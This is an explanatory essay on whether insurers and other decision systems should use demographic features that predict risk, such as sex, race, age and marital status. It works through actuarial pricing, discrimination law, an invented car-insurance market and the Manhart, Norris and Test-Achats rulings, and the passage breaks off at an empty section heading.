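# When AI decision systems should refuse demographic features that predict

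## How insurers set prices and which features the law protects

AI decision systems that approve loans, screen job applicants or price insurance use the facts on a person's file to estimate how likely that person is to default, do the job well or make a claim. Sex, race, age and disability often make these estimates more accurate, but many countries restrict the use of such features. Insurers, courts and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether a true statistic justifies treating people differently. The argument is most exact in insurance, because insurers have to calculate a price for every customer.

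### Expected loss and loading

Most sellers know what a product cost them before they sell it, but an insurer has to estimate the cost of a policy because it is selling a promise to pay if something goes wrong. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for the actuaries who price insurance, starts from this difficulty.

That estimate is the expected loss, the average payout per policy across many similar customers. Actuaries calculate it by multiplying claim frequency (how often customers claim) by the average size of a claim. In an example from a Casualty Actuarial Society textbook chapter (2001), an insurer has 814 claims over 32,458 car years, or about 25 claims per 1,000 cars per year. A car year is one car covered for one year. If the average claim cost 4,000, the expected loss would be about 100 per car per year.

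Hardly any customer costs the insurer exactly 100. At least 97 in every 100 cars have no claim in a given year, and the few that do can cost thousands. The figure still works as a price because, by the law of large numbers, the average payout over enough similar and independent policies is close to the expected loss. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* uses the expected loss as the baseline for that reason. Actuaries usually estimate it from three to seven years of claims. They replace freak losses with a long-run allowance for them and adjust for inflation, since the premium has to cover next year's claims.

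On top of the expected loss comes the loading, the part of the premium that pays for running the business and leaves a profit. Open Actuarial Textbooks' simplified equation is:

premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Fixed expenses are costs such as head-office salaries. Variable expenses, such as sales commission and premium tax, rise with the premium, so they go in the divisor. If the expected loss is 500, fixed expenses are 40, variable expenses are 15 percent and profit is 5 percent, the premium is 540 ÷ 0.80, or 675. The dispute about discrimination is mostly about the expected loss and whose claims the insurer averages to estimate it.

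### Risk classification

Unless required to charge everyone the same price, most insurers practise risk classification, which means sorting customers into groups by features that predict their losses and setting a price for each group. Young drivers pay more than middle-aged ones, for example, and owners of fast cars pay more than owners of slow ones. The practice follows a principle that actuaries call actuarial fairness, which holds that people should pay equal premiums if their expected losses are equal and different premiums if they are not.

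The US actuarial profession is revising its 2005 standard on which features actuaries may use to classify risks. A proposed replacement, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, was open for comment until May 2024, and the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it as still in development. Under the draft, actuaries should have a rational explanation of why a feature is associated with losses, showing that the link is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but they need not prove that the feature causes the losses. They should prefer features that someone can check, such as "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" rather than "blindness". They should also balance how similar a class's members are against how far they can trust its figures, because a very narrow class may contain too few claims to give a reliable average. The draft leaves the treatment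 of protected groups to the law, which actuaries must follow.

Insurers once classified customers by looking them up in a printed manual of rates. Statistical models now do most of the classification. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) sets prices using the two methods now common. One is a generalized linear model, a form of regression. The analyst takes past policies, each with the customer's features and claims, and fits one regression to the number of claims and another to their size. Each regression gives every feature a weight, chosen to best match the past claims. For a new customer, the insurer combines the weights for that customer's features to predict claim frequency and claim size, then multiplies the two.

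The other way is XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It can pick up combinations that no analyst specified, such as youth mattering more in a powerful car. In Boonen and colleagues' tests, it predicted claims more accurately than the regression but produced larger fairness disparities.

Both methods estimate the same quantity. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write Y for a customer's claims, D for the features that law or social norms protect, and X for all the other features. The best-estimate price is then

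μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D],

the expected loss given everything on the file, protected features included. No other price based on the same features has a smaller average squared error. The mathematics offers no help in deciding which features belong in D. Lindholm and colleagues take that list as given from outside.

### Statistical discrimination and prejudice

An insurer that charges a 20-year-old more because 20-year-olds crash more often is practicing statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently based on the average for a group they belong to. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s to explain hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they estimate it from the average for the applicant's group.

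A prejudiced insurer and a statistical discriminator may charge a careful man the same high premium, but they respond differently to evidence. The statistical discriminator charges men more because claims records show a difference, and would stop if the difference disappeared or a better predictor became available, such as a device that records how each customer drives. An insurer that disliked men might charge them more than women with the same expected claims, and would lose good customers to any rival without that prejudice.

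The two are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because a group's average can result from earlier prejudice. If employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to pay for training, and the average that employers later observe confirms the low expectation. An employer who relies on that average may help perpetuate the effects of other people's prejudice without bearing the group any ill will.

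### Protected features, direct and indirect discrimination

A protected feature is a personal characteristic that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Other countries have different lists, and a country may allow the use of a feature in one kind of decision but forbid it in another.

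Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of a protected feature. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of an employer who hires a man rather than a woman because she assumes that women lack the strength for the job. That assumption may be true on average, in which case this would also be statistical discrimination. The act's definition has no exception for true generalisations about sex or race, though other parts of the act make exceptions for particular jobs and services. The definition is looser for age. An employer or business may treat age groups differently if it can show that doing so is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

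Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group without adequate justification. In the notes' example, an employer makes all staff work a shift pattern, and a woman has to leave because she looks after her children at those hours. The pattern disadvantages women more than men because women more often look after children. Even if the employer did not intend this, it has discriminated unless it can justify the pattern. The test is again whether the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

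*A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022), a paper on insurance pricing, notes that direct discrimination corresponds to disparate treatment in American law. The closest American equivalent of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The EEOC, the federal agency for equal employment, explains that under this doctrine a worker first has to prove, usually with statistics, that a neutral practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer is then liable unless it can show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

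That doctrine is now being challenged in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared disparate impact liability under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, unconstitutional. The office reasoned that the doctrine gives too much weight to traits like race at the outset of employment decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The opinion does not change Title VII itself, and private plaintiffs and those relying on state law can still sue, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October 2026 a disparate impact case was on its way to the Supreme Court, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported.

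### An invented car-insurance market

Real portfolios have dozens of features and uncertain estimates, which makes it hard to see how any one rule affects prices. The effect is easier to see in a small invented market of 1,000 drivers, 500 men and 500 women, who work either as builders or in offices. The insurer knows each group's expected claims exactly and charges no loading, so a customer's expected loss can serve as the price.

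| Group | Drivers | Expected yearly claims per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Male builders | 400 | 650 |
| Female builders | 100 | 450 |
| Male office workers | 100 | 550 |
| Female office workers | 400 | 350 |

Total expected claims come to 500,000, or 500 per driver. Compare a man and a woman in the same job, and the man's expected claims are 200 higher, whichever job it is. Compare a builder and an office worker of the same sex, and the builder's are 100 higher. One line therefore describes the whole market:

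expected claims = 350 + 200 (if male) + 100 (if a builder)

Given enough data, a regression on this market's claims would recover those two weights. Comparing only the average claims of men and women would overstate the difference associated with sex itself. Men average 630 and women 370, but 60 of that 260 gap comes from their jobs, since four in five men are builders and only one in five women are. The regression holds the job fixed and so isolates the 200 associated with sex. It doesn't explain why men in this market claim more. They might drive further, faster or at more dangerous hours.

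The averages also don't show that most people make no claim in a given year, even in the group with the highest price. Suppose every claim costs 5,000 and nobody claims twice in a year. Then 13 in 100 male builders make a claim, as do 7 in 100 female office workers. The other 87 male builders cost the insurer nothing that year, but each still pays 650.

An insurer that charges the figures in the table is charging the best-estimate price, but it is also discriminating directly, since two builders whose files differ only by sex pay 650 and 450. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states more generally that the best-estimate price is the most accurate one available and that it discriminates directly because it depends explicitly on the protected feature. Charging by occupation instead is a neutral rule, but 400 of the 500 builders are men, so a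 surcharge on builders falls mainly on men. Whether that counts as indirect discrimination depends on whether the insurer can justify the surcharge.

Expected claims differ twice as much by sex as by occupation, and an insurer can record sex at almost no cost. Refusing to use such a strong predictor therefore needs a justification.

Some hold that insurers should price by every feature that predicts losses. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* (1980) calls grouping similar risks to set prices "a fundamental precept of any workable private, voluntary insurance system". Others hold that some features should be off limits however well they predict, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals rather than as samples of a sex or race. Many laws let an insurer use a protected feature only when it can justify doing so, for instance with sound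 data on a real difference in risk. A more recent proposal, which Lindholm and colleagues have worked out mathematically, is that the insurer should use sex when estimating the model and then average it out of the price, since a model fitted without sex can bring back much of its effect through a proxy such as occupation.

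## The case for pricing by every feature that predicts

People who want insurers to price by every predictive feature usually argue that this is fair as well as good business. They hold that customers should pay the cost they are expected to add to the pool. The best estimate of that cost uses all the available information, and an insurer that ignores some of it makes lower-risk customers pay for higher-risk ones.

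Suppose the insurer in the invented car market ignores both sex and occupation and charges all 1,000 drivers 500. Each female office worker has expected claims of 350, so she pays 150 too much, and each female builder pays 50 too much. Each male builder pays 150 too little, and each male office worker pays 50 too little. This moves 65,000 of the 500,000 in premiums from women to men. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, where some customers pay more than their expected loss and others pay less.

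### Efficiency and fairness

Arrow's 1963 paper on medical care is a classic statement of the economic case. Arrow called a premium actuarially fair if it equals the buyer's average loss. People who dislike risk would rather pay that amount for certain than face a risky loss with the same average, so insurance at a fair price makes them better off. An insurer that pools many independent risks takes on little risk itself. Arrow wrote that insurance requires "a maximum possible discrimination of risks" to bring its full social benefit, which means that groups that fall ill more often should pay higher premiums. Equal premiums redistribute income from people who are rarely ill to people who are often ill. Arrow thought that real competition would end equal premiums, because a rival could attract healthy members with a lower price and leave the original plan with the most expensive ones, which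 is called adverse selection.

This argument concerns total welfare and doesn't show that anyone deserves a particular price. The law professor Kenneth Abraham (1985) considered both questions in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*. Classification affects how safely people behave, since a surcharge on fast cars gives drivers a reason to buy slower ones. It also has moral implications, because it determines how people share risk. Abraham did not think that one consideration simply outweighed the other, and wrote that attitudes to insurance keep "pulling in two directions", towards assessing each risk and towards spreading it.

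Insurers also argue that they need risk classification to match premiums to costs and stay solvent in a competitive market. A trade association of home insurers made this argument when it sued the US housing department, seeking an exemption from disparate impact claims for pricing based on risk. The association could point to a federal appeals court's 1992 remark that "risk discrimination is not race discrimination", but it lost the case, *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024).

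A newer defence rests on equality. In *Premium Justice*, Pantin (2025) argues that insurers should try to equalise the benefit customers get from insurance, not the price they pay. The benefit is the most a customer would pay minus the actual premium. In Pantin's example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, while David expects $3,500. Each would pay up to 25 percent more than his expected costs to avoid the uncertainty.

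| | Expected costs | Most he would pay | Benefit if both pay $4,250 | Benefit if each pays his expected costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | $5,000 | $6,250 | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| David | $3,500 | $4,375 | $125 | $875 |

The total benefit is $2,125 either way, but risk-based prices divide it more evenly. Pantin reasons that neither man has a greater claim to the benefit, since neither can form a pool without the other.

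Pantin states that the result depends on two assumptions: people with higher expected losses are willing to pay more for cover, and a dollar is worth as much to Charles as to David. If the disease has left Charles poor, the second assumption fails. Pantin also considers only the gains from the insurance contract, not the rest of the two men's lives. Someone who thinks Charles is already owed something for his bad luck will not accept that restriction.

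### "Unfair discrimination" in state law

In the United States, the states do most insurance regulation, and their rules largely follow actuarial fairness. All of them let insurers price by risk, and many require it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted. They also forbid "unfair discrimination", but the phrase traditionally means price differences that don't reflect differences in expected cost.

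Michigan's insurance code, which is typical, treats two rates for the same coverage as unfairly discriminatory unless differences in the customers' losses and expenses, or in the uncertainty of those losses, reasonably explain the gap. The insurer must support that explanation with a reasonable classification system, sound actuarial principles where they apply, and credible statistics. The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1013* (2026) contains the full standard and proposes an addition to it.

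Under this standard alone, an insurer in the invented market may charge a male builder 650 and a female builder 450, because their expected claims differ by 200. It may not charge one female builder 450 and another 500 without a reason connected to cost. Britain's definition of direct discrimination rules out charging the man more than the woman.

States also restrict the use of particular features. Michigan's code section on *Unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices* bars insurers from refusing cover because of race or sex, but allows different rates by occupation if the insurer has actuarial support and loss statistics. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz write in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* that insurers "are in the business of discrimination". Pantin reports that when they surveyed state laws in 2014, they were surprised by how rarely states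 ban the use of suspect traits outright. Other bodies of law are stricter. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court used federal employment law to stop an employer from charging women more for their pensions. Colorado has since widened its definition of unfair discrimination.

The existence of these laws doesn't settle whether they are wise. Wortham (1985), a law professor, denied that state law expresses any such judgement, and argued that regulators should start from the fact that many people need insurance. Mortgage lenders usually require home insurance, for example, so as the appeals court noted, people who can't get insurance can't get a loan to buy a house.

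### Which average is a person's true cost

The argument from actuarial fairness rests on the assumption that each customer brings one definite expected cost to the pool, but a woman who works as a builder in the invented market has several. The average driver costs 500, the average builder 610, the average woman 370 and the average female builder 450. She belongs to all four groups, and all four averages are correct. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

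Her expected cost depends on what the insurer records, so coming from the narrowest group does not make 450 her real cost. Suppose the insurer starts to record who drives at night and finds that half the female builders do, with expected claims of 600, while the other half have expected claims of 300. Her price now rises or falls by 150, although nothing about her or her driving has changed. More detail would move it again. An insurer with perfect foresight would know whether she will claim 5,000 or nothing, and there would be no risk left to insure. Arrow noticed a real case of this when he wrote that insurance against a chronic illness is "probably pointless" for people who already have it.

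Insurers stop refining their risk classes when another distinction would cost more than it brings in. Pantin gives this as one reason why real prices never reach perfect actuarial fairness. Careful young men therefore subsidise reckless ones as long as telling them apart is too expensive.

Defenders can answer that their case doesn't require a single true risk. Given what the insurer has on file, 450 predicts the woman's claims better than 370 or 610, and ignoring her sex would make the estimate worse. When better information becomes affordable, the insurer should use that too. Oxera's *‘Equality’ in insurance pricing* (2013) makes this argument about young drivers. Oxera, a consultancy that has written reports for insurers' associations, answers complaints about crude classes by recommending more risk-based pricing, using devices that record how a person drives so that a careful young man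 can prove he is careful.

This reply is good on accuracy but weaker on fairness. If the woman is owed a price of 450 only because the insurer did not buy data on night driving, the price she is owed depends on the insurer's budget. Actuarial fairness works better as a rule for using the available information than as an account of what each person deserves to pay.

Much of what counts as a cross-subsidy over one year may be a fair price over a lifetime. Arrow, despite favouring fine distinctions, pointed out that a health plan with equal premiums also insures its members against becoming a bad risk later. A healthy 30-year-old who seems to overpay is partly buying a promise that her premium won't jump if her health fails. Arrow compared this to level-premium life insurance, where the premium stays the same each year although the risk of death rises with age. This defence of equal premiums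 suits health better than sex or race, because few people risk moving from one sex or race to another.

### Risks that people did not choose

The claim that people should bear their own expected cost is easier to accept when they can lower it, as a driver can by slowing down, than when it comes from their genes. In *The Functions of Insurance and the Fairness of Genetic Underwriting* (2004), the philosopher Norman Daniels argues that actuarial fairness is not the same as moral fairness. Anyone who infers moral fairness from actuarial fairness has to assume that healthy people are entitled to profit from their good health, which is what critics dispute. In *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* (2015), Xavier Landes treats insurance as a form of cooperation and questions whether risk-based premiums share its gains and burdens fairly when people are not responsible for much of their risk.

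Both objections are close to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck rather than choice. Pantin replies that a ban on pricing by unchosen features would not reliably help the unlucky. Suppose poor families live in modest houses beside a forest that often burns, rich families live in inherited mansions far from it, and nobody in either place chose where they live. If insurers cannot use any unchosen feature, the poor families stop paying extra for the fire risk, but they also stop paying less for having cheap houses, so they could end up better or worse off.

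Joseph Heath, in *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting*, also rejects the main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust. Private insurance works because people who face uncertain losses all gain by pooling them. Customers have no such reason to pay for misfortunes that have already happened to other people. Heath grants there may be a moral case for paying, but he thinks that to impose this on insurers by law is "essentially to argue that there should not be a marketplace". On this view, the government should help unlucky people through taxes and benefits.

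Oxera's proposal for flood insurance shows how that could work. Most households would keep paying according to their flood risk. Those in the most exposed areas could buy a policy at a fixed premium, with a subsidy from taxpayers or from all household policies. The fixed premium would still be higher than most people pay, so builders would have a reason to avoid flood plains.

The reply is less convincing where no such help exists. Legislatures often fail to pass the taxes that the argument relies on, and Pantin concedes that the case against risk-based pricing is strong if regulating insurers is the only realistic way to guarantee a basic need. Pantin also reports a finding by Logue and Avraham that insurance rules can sometimes redistribute more cheaply than taxes. To compensate carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, a government would have to identify them and estimate the size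 of their disadvantage. If insurers cannot use the gene to set prices, premiums adjust by roughly the right amount without any official having to calculate it.

The defenders show that banning a feature is often a clumsy way to help people, but they have not shown that someone with a dangerous gene should bear its cost alone. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether taxpayers or other policyholders should share that cost.

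### Race-based life insurance

An insurer's averages can also be correct and still reflect an injustice. In 1881 the Prudential Insurance Company of America, which sold small life policies to working-class families for a few cents a week, cut benefits for Black adults by a third while still charging them the same premiums as white customers. Prudential's reason was that its Black policyholders died younger. Megan Wolff tells the history in *The Myth of the Actuary* (2006).

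Massachusetts banned racial distinctions in life insurance rates and benefits in 1884, through a bill from Julius Chappelle, a Black state legislator. Insurers cited mortality statistics in the debate. The historian Dan Bouk's *How Our Days Became Numbered* (2015) reports that the bill's supporters answered that death rates from the years around slavery did not establish how long free citizens would live. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey passed similar laws over the next ten years. The laws did not require insurers' agents to solicit anyone, so many insurers responded by no longer seeking Black customers.

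Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, supplied a scientific-looking case for avoiding Black customers. In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), he collected hundreds of pages of figures on death and disease. He concluded that inherited racial traits, rather than living conditions, caused the high death rate of Black Americans, and predicted that they would gradually die out.

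Hoffman's prediction of extinction turned out to be badly wrong. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, reviewing the book in 1897, pointed out that white residents of several European cities had recently died at rates as high as those of Black Americans or higher, yet nobody took this as proof that Europeans were dying out. Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, questioned the census counts behind Hoffman's argument and attributed the deaths to the conditions Black Americans had to live in.

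A defender of actuarial fairness can say that Hoffman was a bad statistician who confused an association with a cause, and that an insurer with proper data on housing, work and health would have had less use for race. That answers Hoffman, but not Prudential's decision in 1881 to adjust its benefits to match a real difference in death rates. Actuarial fairness does not depend on why a group's losses are higher, and the draft professional standard of 2024 likewise calls for a rational explanation of the link without proof of a cause. If bad housing and poor medical care shortened people's lives, their families also received a smaller benefit as a result.

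Many defenders of pricing by every predictive feature accept an exception. Pantin allows that even an accurate classification may be wrong if it marks some people as inferior or keeps them in a subordinate position. A defender who accepts this can no longer justify using a feature solely because it predicts. Race-based pricing of life insurance lasted a long time. In 2001 a federal appeals court let Black customers of Liberty National pursue claims that the company had sold them life policies with higher premiums and lower benefits than white customers' policies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

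### Pricing by willingness to pay

Actuarial fairness also limits what insurers may do. Two male builders in the invented market both have expected claims of 650. One compares prices every year, while the other has renewed for a decade without comparing them. An insurer that can predict this difference might charge the loyal customer 720, a practice regulators call price optimization. The feature it uses predicts whether a customer will leave, not how much he will claim. Because the two men have equal expected claims, actuarial fairness requires equal premiums.

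Pantin's equality argument would not protect the loyal man from being charged more. As Pantin notes, if a seller charged every customer the most that customer would pay, they would all receive the same benefit, which is none. The objection has to come from the idea that people should pay for the costs they bring. Competition should also stop the practice, but only if enough customers shop around.

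The Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services told insurers that state law already prohibited price optimization as unfairly discriminatory (*DIFS Issues Bulletin to Lower Costs, Protect Michiganders from Discrimination*, 2024). In June 2026, state senator Jeremy Moss introduced a bill to write the ban into statute. Twenty other states already had a ban, according to Michigan Advance's *Moss introduces bill to ban ‘predatory’ price optimization by insurance companies* (2026). The original bill covered any price based on "factors that are unrelated to risk of loss", including estimates of a customer's willingness to pay more.

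The insurers' trade group in Michigan supported a ban "in concept" but feared that this one would also outlaw some discounts, Michigan Public reported in *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior* (2026). In August, the state House narrowed the definition to charges based on a customer's "price tolerance" that lead to "rate or premium adjustments that are not actuarially justified". The House passed the bill 97 to 7, the Senate agreed to the changes, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it on September 21, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026). The ban took effect immediately, according to Santiago's *Michigan bans price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking* (2026).

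The narrower wording may not justify the discounts. If an insurer charges 600 to keep the builder who shops around, his expected claims are still 650. The discount has no actuarial basis, so it is unfair for the same reason as the loyal man's surcharge.

It is unclear how many insurers the law will affect. West Virginia's insurance commissioner warned in October 2026 that some companies there may be using price optimization. According to *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026), the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, replied that no American property or casualty insurer uses it. Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America suspects that insurers still use it under another name, such as "retention model". He told Michigan Public that regulators should make executives declare, under penalty of perjury, that their rates contain no price optimization under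 any name.

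## The case for refusing some features whatever they predict

Actuarial fairness forbids price differences that don't reflect expected claims, such as a surcharge on loyal customers. It gives insurers no reason to ignore sex, race or age when those features predict claims, so the case for ignoring them needs a different argument. Courts have tried to provide one in three well-known rulings on sex and insurance, but each ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests.

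### *Manhart*: higher contributions for women

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary drew equal monthly pensions, but women would on average live a few years longer and so draw theirs for longer. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84 percent more than comparable men, which left them with less take-home pay. Female employees sued in 1973 and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978).

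Both sides accepted that women live longer on average. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which bars an employer from discriminating against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and got nothing back for it in retirement. Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" was not reason enough to penalise a person it did not fit.

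The department objected that men would subsidise women if it dropped the extra charge. Stevens replied that every group plan contains cross-subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. Stevens also rejected the claim that the department had based the charge on longevity rather than sex, since sex was the only factor it had considered. He suggested that men's heavier smoking might explain a good part of the gap in life expectancy.

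Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by William Rehnquist. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, Burger argued, but nobody can learn how long she will live until long after the fund has set her contribution. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable average in that situation. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted the U.S. Supreme Court's result but doubted its reasoning, and called life expectancy a "nonstigmatizing factor".

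The ruling covered only unequal contributions to an employer-run pension fund. Stevens wrote that employers could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market, where insurers would probably offer a woman less per month. The insurance law scholar Spencer Kimball argued in *Reverse Sex Discrimination* (1979) that fairness required such equal contributions, since they give men and women equal pay and buy pensions of equal actuarial value.

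### *Norris*: lower pensions for the same contributions

Arizona let state employees defer part of their wages until retirement and then take the money as a lump sum, as payments over a fixed period, or as an annuity, which pays a monthly sum for life. The state chose private insurers to provide the annuities, and all of these insurers paid women less per month than men. Nathalie Norris, who joined the plan in 1975, would have received $320 a month, compared with $354 for a man who had invested the same amount (Education Week, 1983).

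In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it had treated men and women equally because their annuities had about the same actuarial value. Leaving interest aside, a man who draws $354 a month for 16 years receives $67,968, and so does a woman who draws $320 a month for 17.7 years. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that the annuities were equal in value only on the assumption that an employer may use sex to predict how long someone will live, which the Court had ruled out in *Manhart*. The insurers' tables sorted people of the same age by sex alone, ignoring smoking, drinking, weight and medical history.

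Marshall also argued that if accuracy justified using a life expectancy table based on sex, it would also justify using one based on race, since actuaries could find differences between races too. Title VII treats race and sex alike, with a few narrow exceptions that did not apply to pensions.

Five justices held the plan unlawful. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Title VII's concern for the individual has little relevance to insurance, since annuities exist because nobody can predict how long one person will live. Powell also pointed out that Arizona had stopped offering annuities after it lost in the appeals court. Employees who still wanted one had to take a lump sum, pay tax on it and buy an annuity on the open market, most likely from an insurer that priced by sex.

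Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the deciding vote, stressed that the ruling was narrow. If an employer pays equal wages and local shops charge women more, she wrote, the employer has not discriminated. By the same reasoning, Title VII does not apply to an insurer that sells an annuity directly to a customer. O'Connor also joined the dissenters in limiting the remedy to future contributions, so the new rule applied only to benefits from contributions made after August 1, 1983, as Yohalem, a researcher at the Social Security Administration, explained. Congress was then debating whether to ban the use of sex in all insurance, but it never did.

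### *Test-Achats*: an exemption without an end date

A 2004 European Union directive required member states to stop insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits in new contracts after December 21, 2007. But another clause let states permit proportionate differences where sex was a "determining factor" in the risk and accurate data supported them. States that used this exemption had to review it after five years, but they did not have to end it.

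Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the Belgian law together with two men who paid more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). The judges reasoned that the directive's drafters wanted equal premiums and benefits, and had therefore assumed that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance. An exemption that could last indefinitely worked against that aim, so the judges declared it invalid from December 21, 2012.

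The judges relied on the legislation to decide whether men and women are in comparable situations when their expected claims differ, and did not examine the question themselves. Kokott (2010) wrote in the advisory opinion before the judgment, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, that EU lawmakers could in principle have left insurance out of the directive altogether.

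Kokott had made a broader argument to the court. According to Out-Law News, she accepted that "clearly demonstrable biological differences" might justify unequal treatment, but thought that many other factors, including economic and social conditions, also shape insurance risks. She also called it "extremely inappropriate" to link risks to inborn qualities such as race and gender, Courthouse News reported. The judges reached the outcome she recommended but did not rely on those claims.

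Critics on both sides wanted more reasoning from the court. In *Injustice by Generalization*, the law professor Erich Schanze complained that the judges removed the exception without examining the doubtful rule behind it, and cited a newspaper report that the change had made insurance more expensive for everyone. In *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, Lima Rego (2014) welcomed the result but thought the court had said too little about how to tell an acceptable criterion from discrimination.

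### Marital status and domestic violence

An answer to Lima Rego's question has to work for features other than sex. Race, age and smoking are useful comparisons, because many people who would ban pricing by race accept that insurers charge smokers more. Marital status and a history of domestic violence are less familiar examples, and both have led to disputes.

In September 2026, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status to set rates. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers rely mainly on a driver's safety record, yearly mileage and years of experience, but they may add other factors that the commissioner approves. Marital status has been one of these since 1996, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Lara said the price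 of car insurance "should be based on how you drive, not whether you're married".

Lara also said that marital status has nothing to do with how people drive. This separate objection is doubtful. InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* (2026) explains that regulators may approve optional factors only if they are substantially related to risk. In a New Zealand study published in 2004, Gary Whitlock and colleagues found that people who had never married were about twice as likely as married people to suffer an injury while driving, after adjusting for age and other differences. If such findings hold in California, supporters of the ban have to argue that insurers should ignore marital status even though it predicts claims.

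In 1994 the staff of a congressional subcommittee surveyed 16 large American insurers and found that eight considered domestic violence when deciding whom to insure or what to charge. Some women learned that an insurer had turned them down because their medical records mentioned a partner's violence. The insurers had a statistical argument, since a woman whose partner has beaten her is more likely to be injured or die. The law professor Deborah Hellman discussed the case in *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (1997) and argued that accurate pricing can still be unfair. Most states later banned insurers from using domestic violence in these decisions.

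### Treating people as individuals

Stevens's argument in *Manhart* assumes that a decision-maker owes each person treatment that fits that person, and that a group average doesn't fit many of the group's members. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer questioned what fitting treatment to a person could mean, arguing in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003) that all prediction generalises. A doctor who examines one patient relies on what happened to earlier patients with similar symptoms. How hard a driver brakes predicts claims only because other drivers who braked that way had more crashes. An insurer that uses driving records instead of sex has replaced one generalisation with another.

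The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that generalisations are unavoidable. In *We Are All Different* (2011), he proposes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this definition, the insurer in *Norris* failed to treat the woman as an individual when it never asked whether she smoked. But it would also fail to do so if it ignored her sex, provided that sex improves the prediction and is easy to record.

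Benjamin Eidelson gives a narrower account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that respecting people as individuals requires recognizing that they partly shape their own lives through their choices. The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how a person has made those choices, and must not judge the person's likely choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose otherwise. Asking how someone has driven therefore matters more than asking for another fact about their birth, even if both improve the prediction equally.

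Eidelson's account explains the appeal of Lara's slogan. A driver's record is evidence of the driver's choices, and being unmarried is only weak evidence of them. The account also supports a surcharge on smokers. But it does not forbid an insurer from using sex, age or marital status alongside the driving record, provided the insurer gives the record due weight. In the invented car market, a careful male builder could object if the insurer ignored his clean record, but not simply because the insurer also counted his sex.

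Burger's objection in *Manhart*, that an insurer has only averages to use if no evidence can show which women will die early, is harder to answer. Marshall replied in *Norris* that some jobs also have no test for the skill an employer needs, and Title VII still forbids the employer to use race or sex as a substitute. This is convincing as an account of the statute, but as an argument about fairness it assumes that race and sex are special, when the demand for individual treatment was supposed to explain why they are.

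Schauer gave a different reason for ignoring some accurate generalisations about race and sex: people tend to overuse them. A police officer who knows that a group commits slightly more of some crime may treat membership as strong evidence of guilt. Banning the feature can then produce better decisions than allowing it. This argument applies best to human judgement. A regression gives sex the weight that best fits past insurance claims, and if that weight is too large, an actuary can measure the error and correct it.

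### Features that people cannot control

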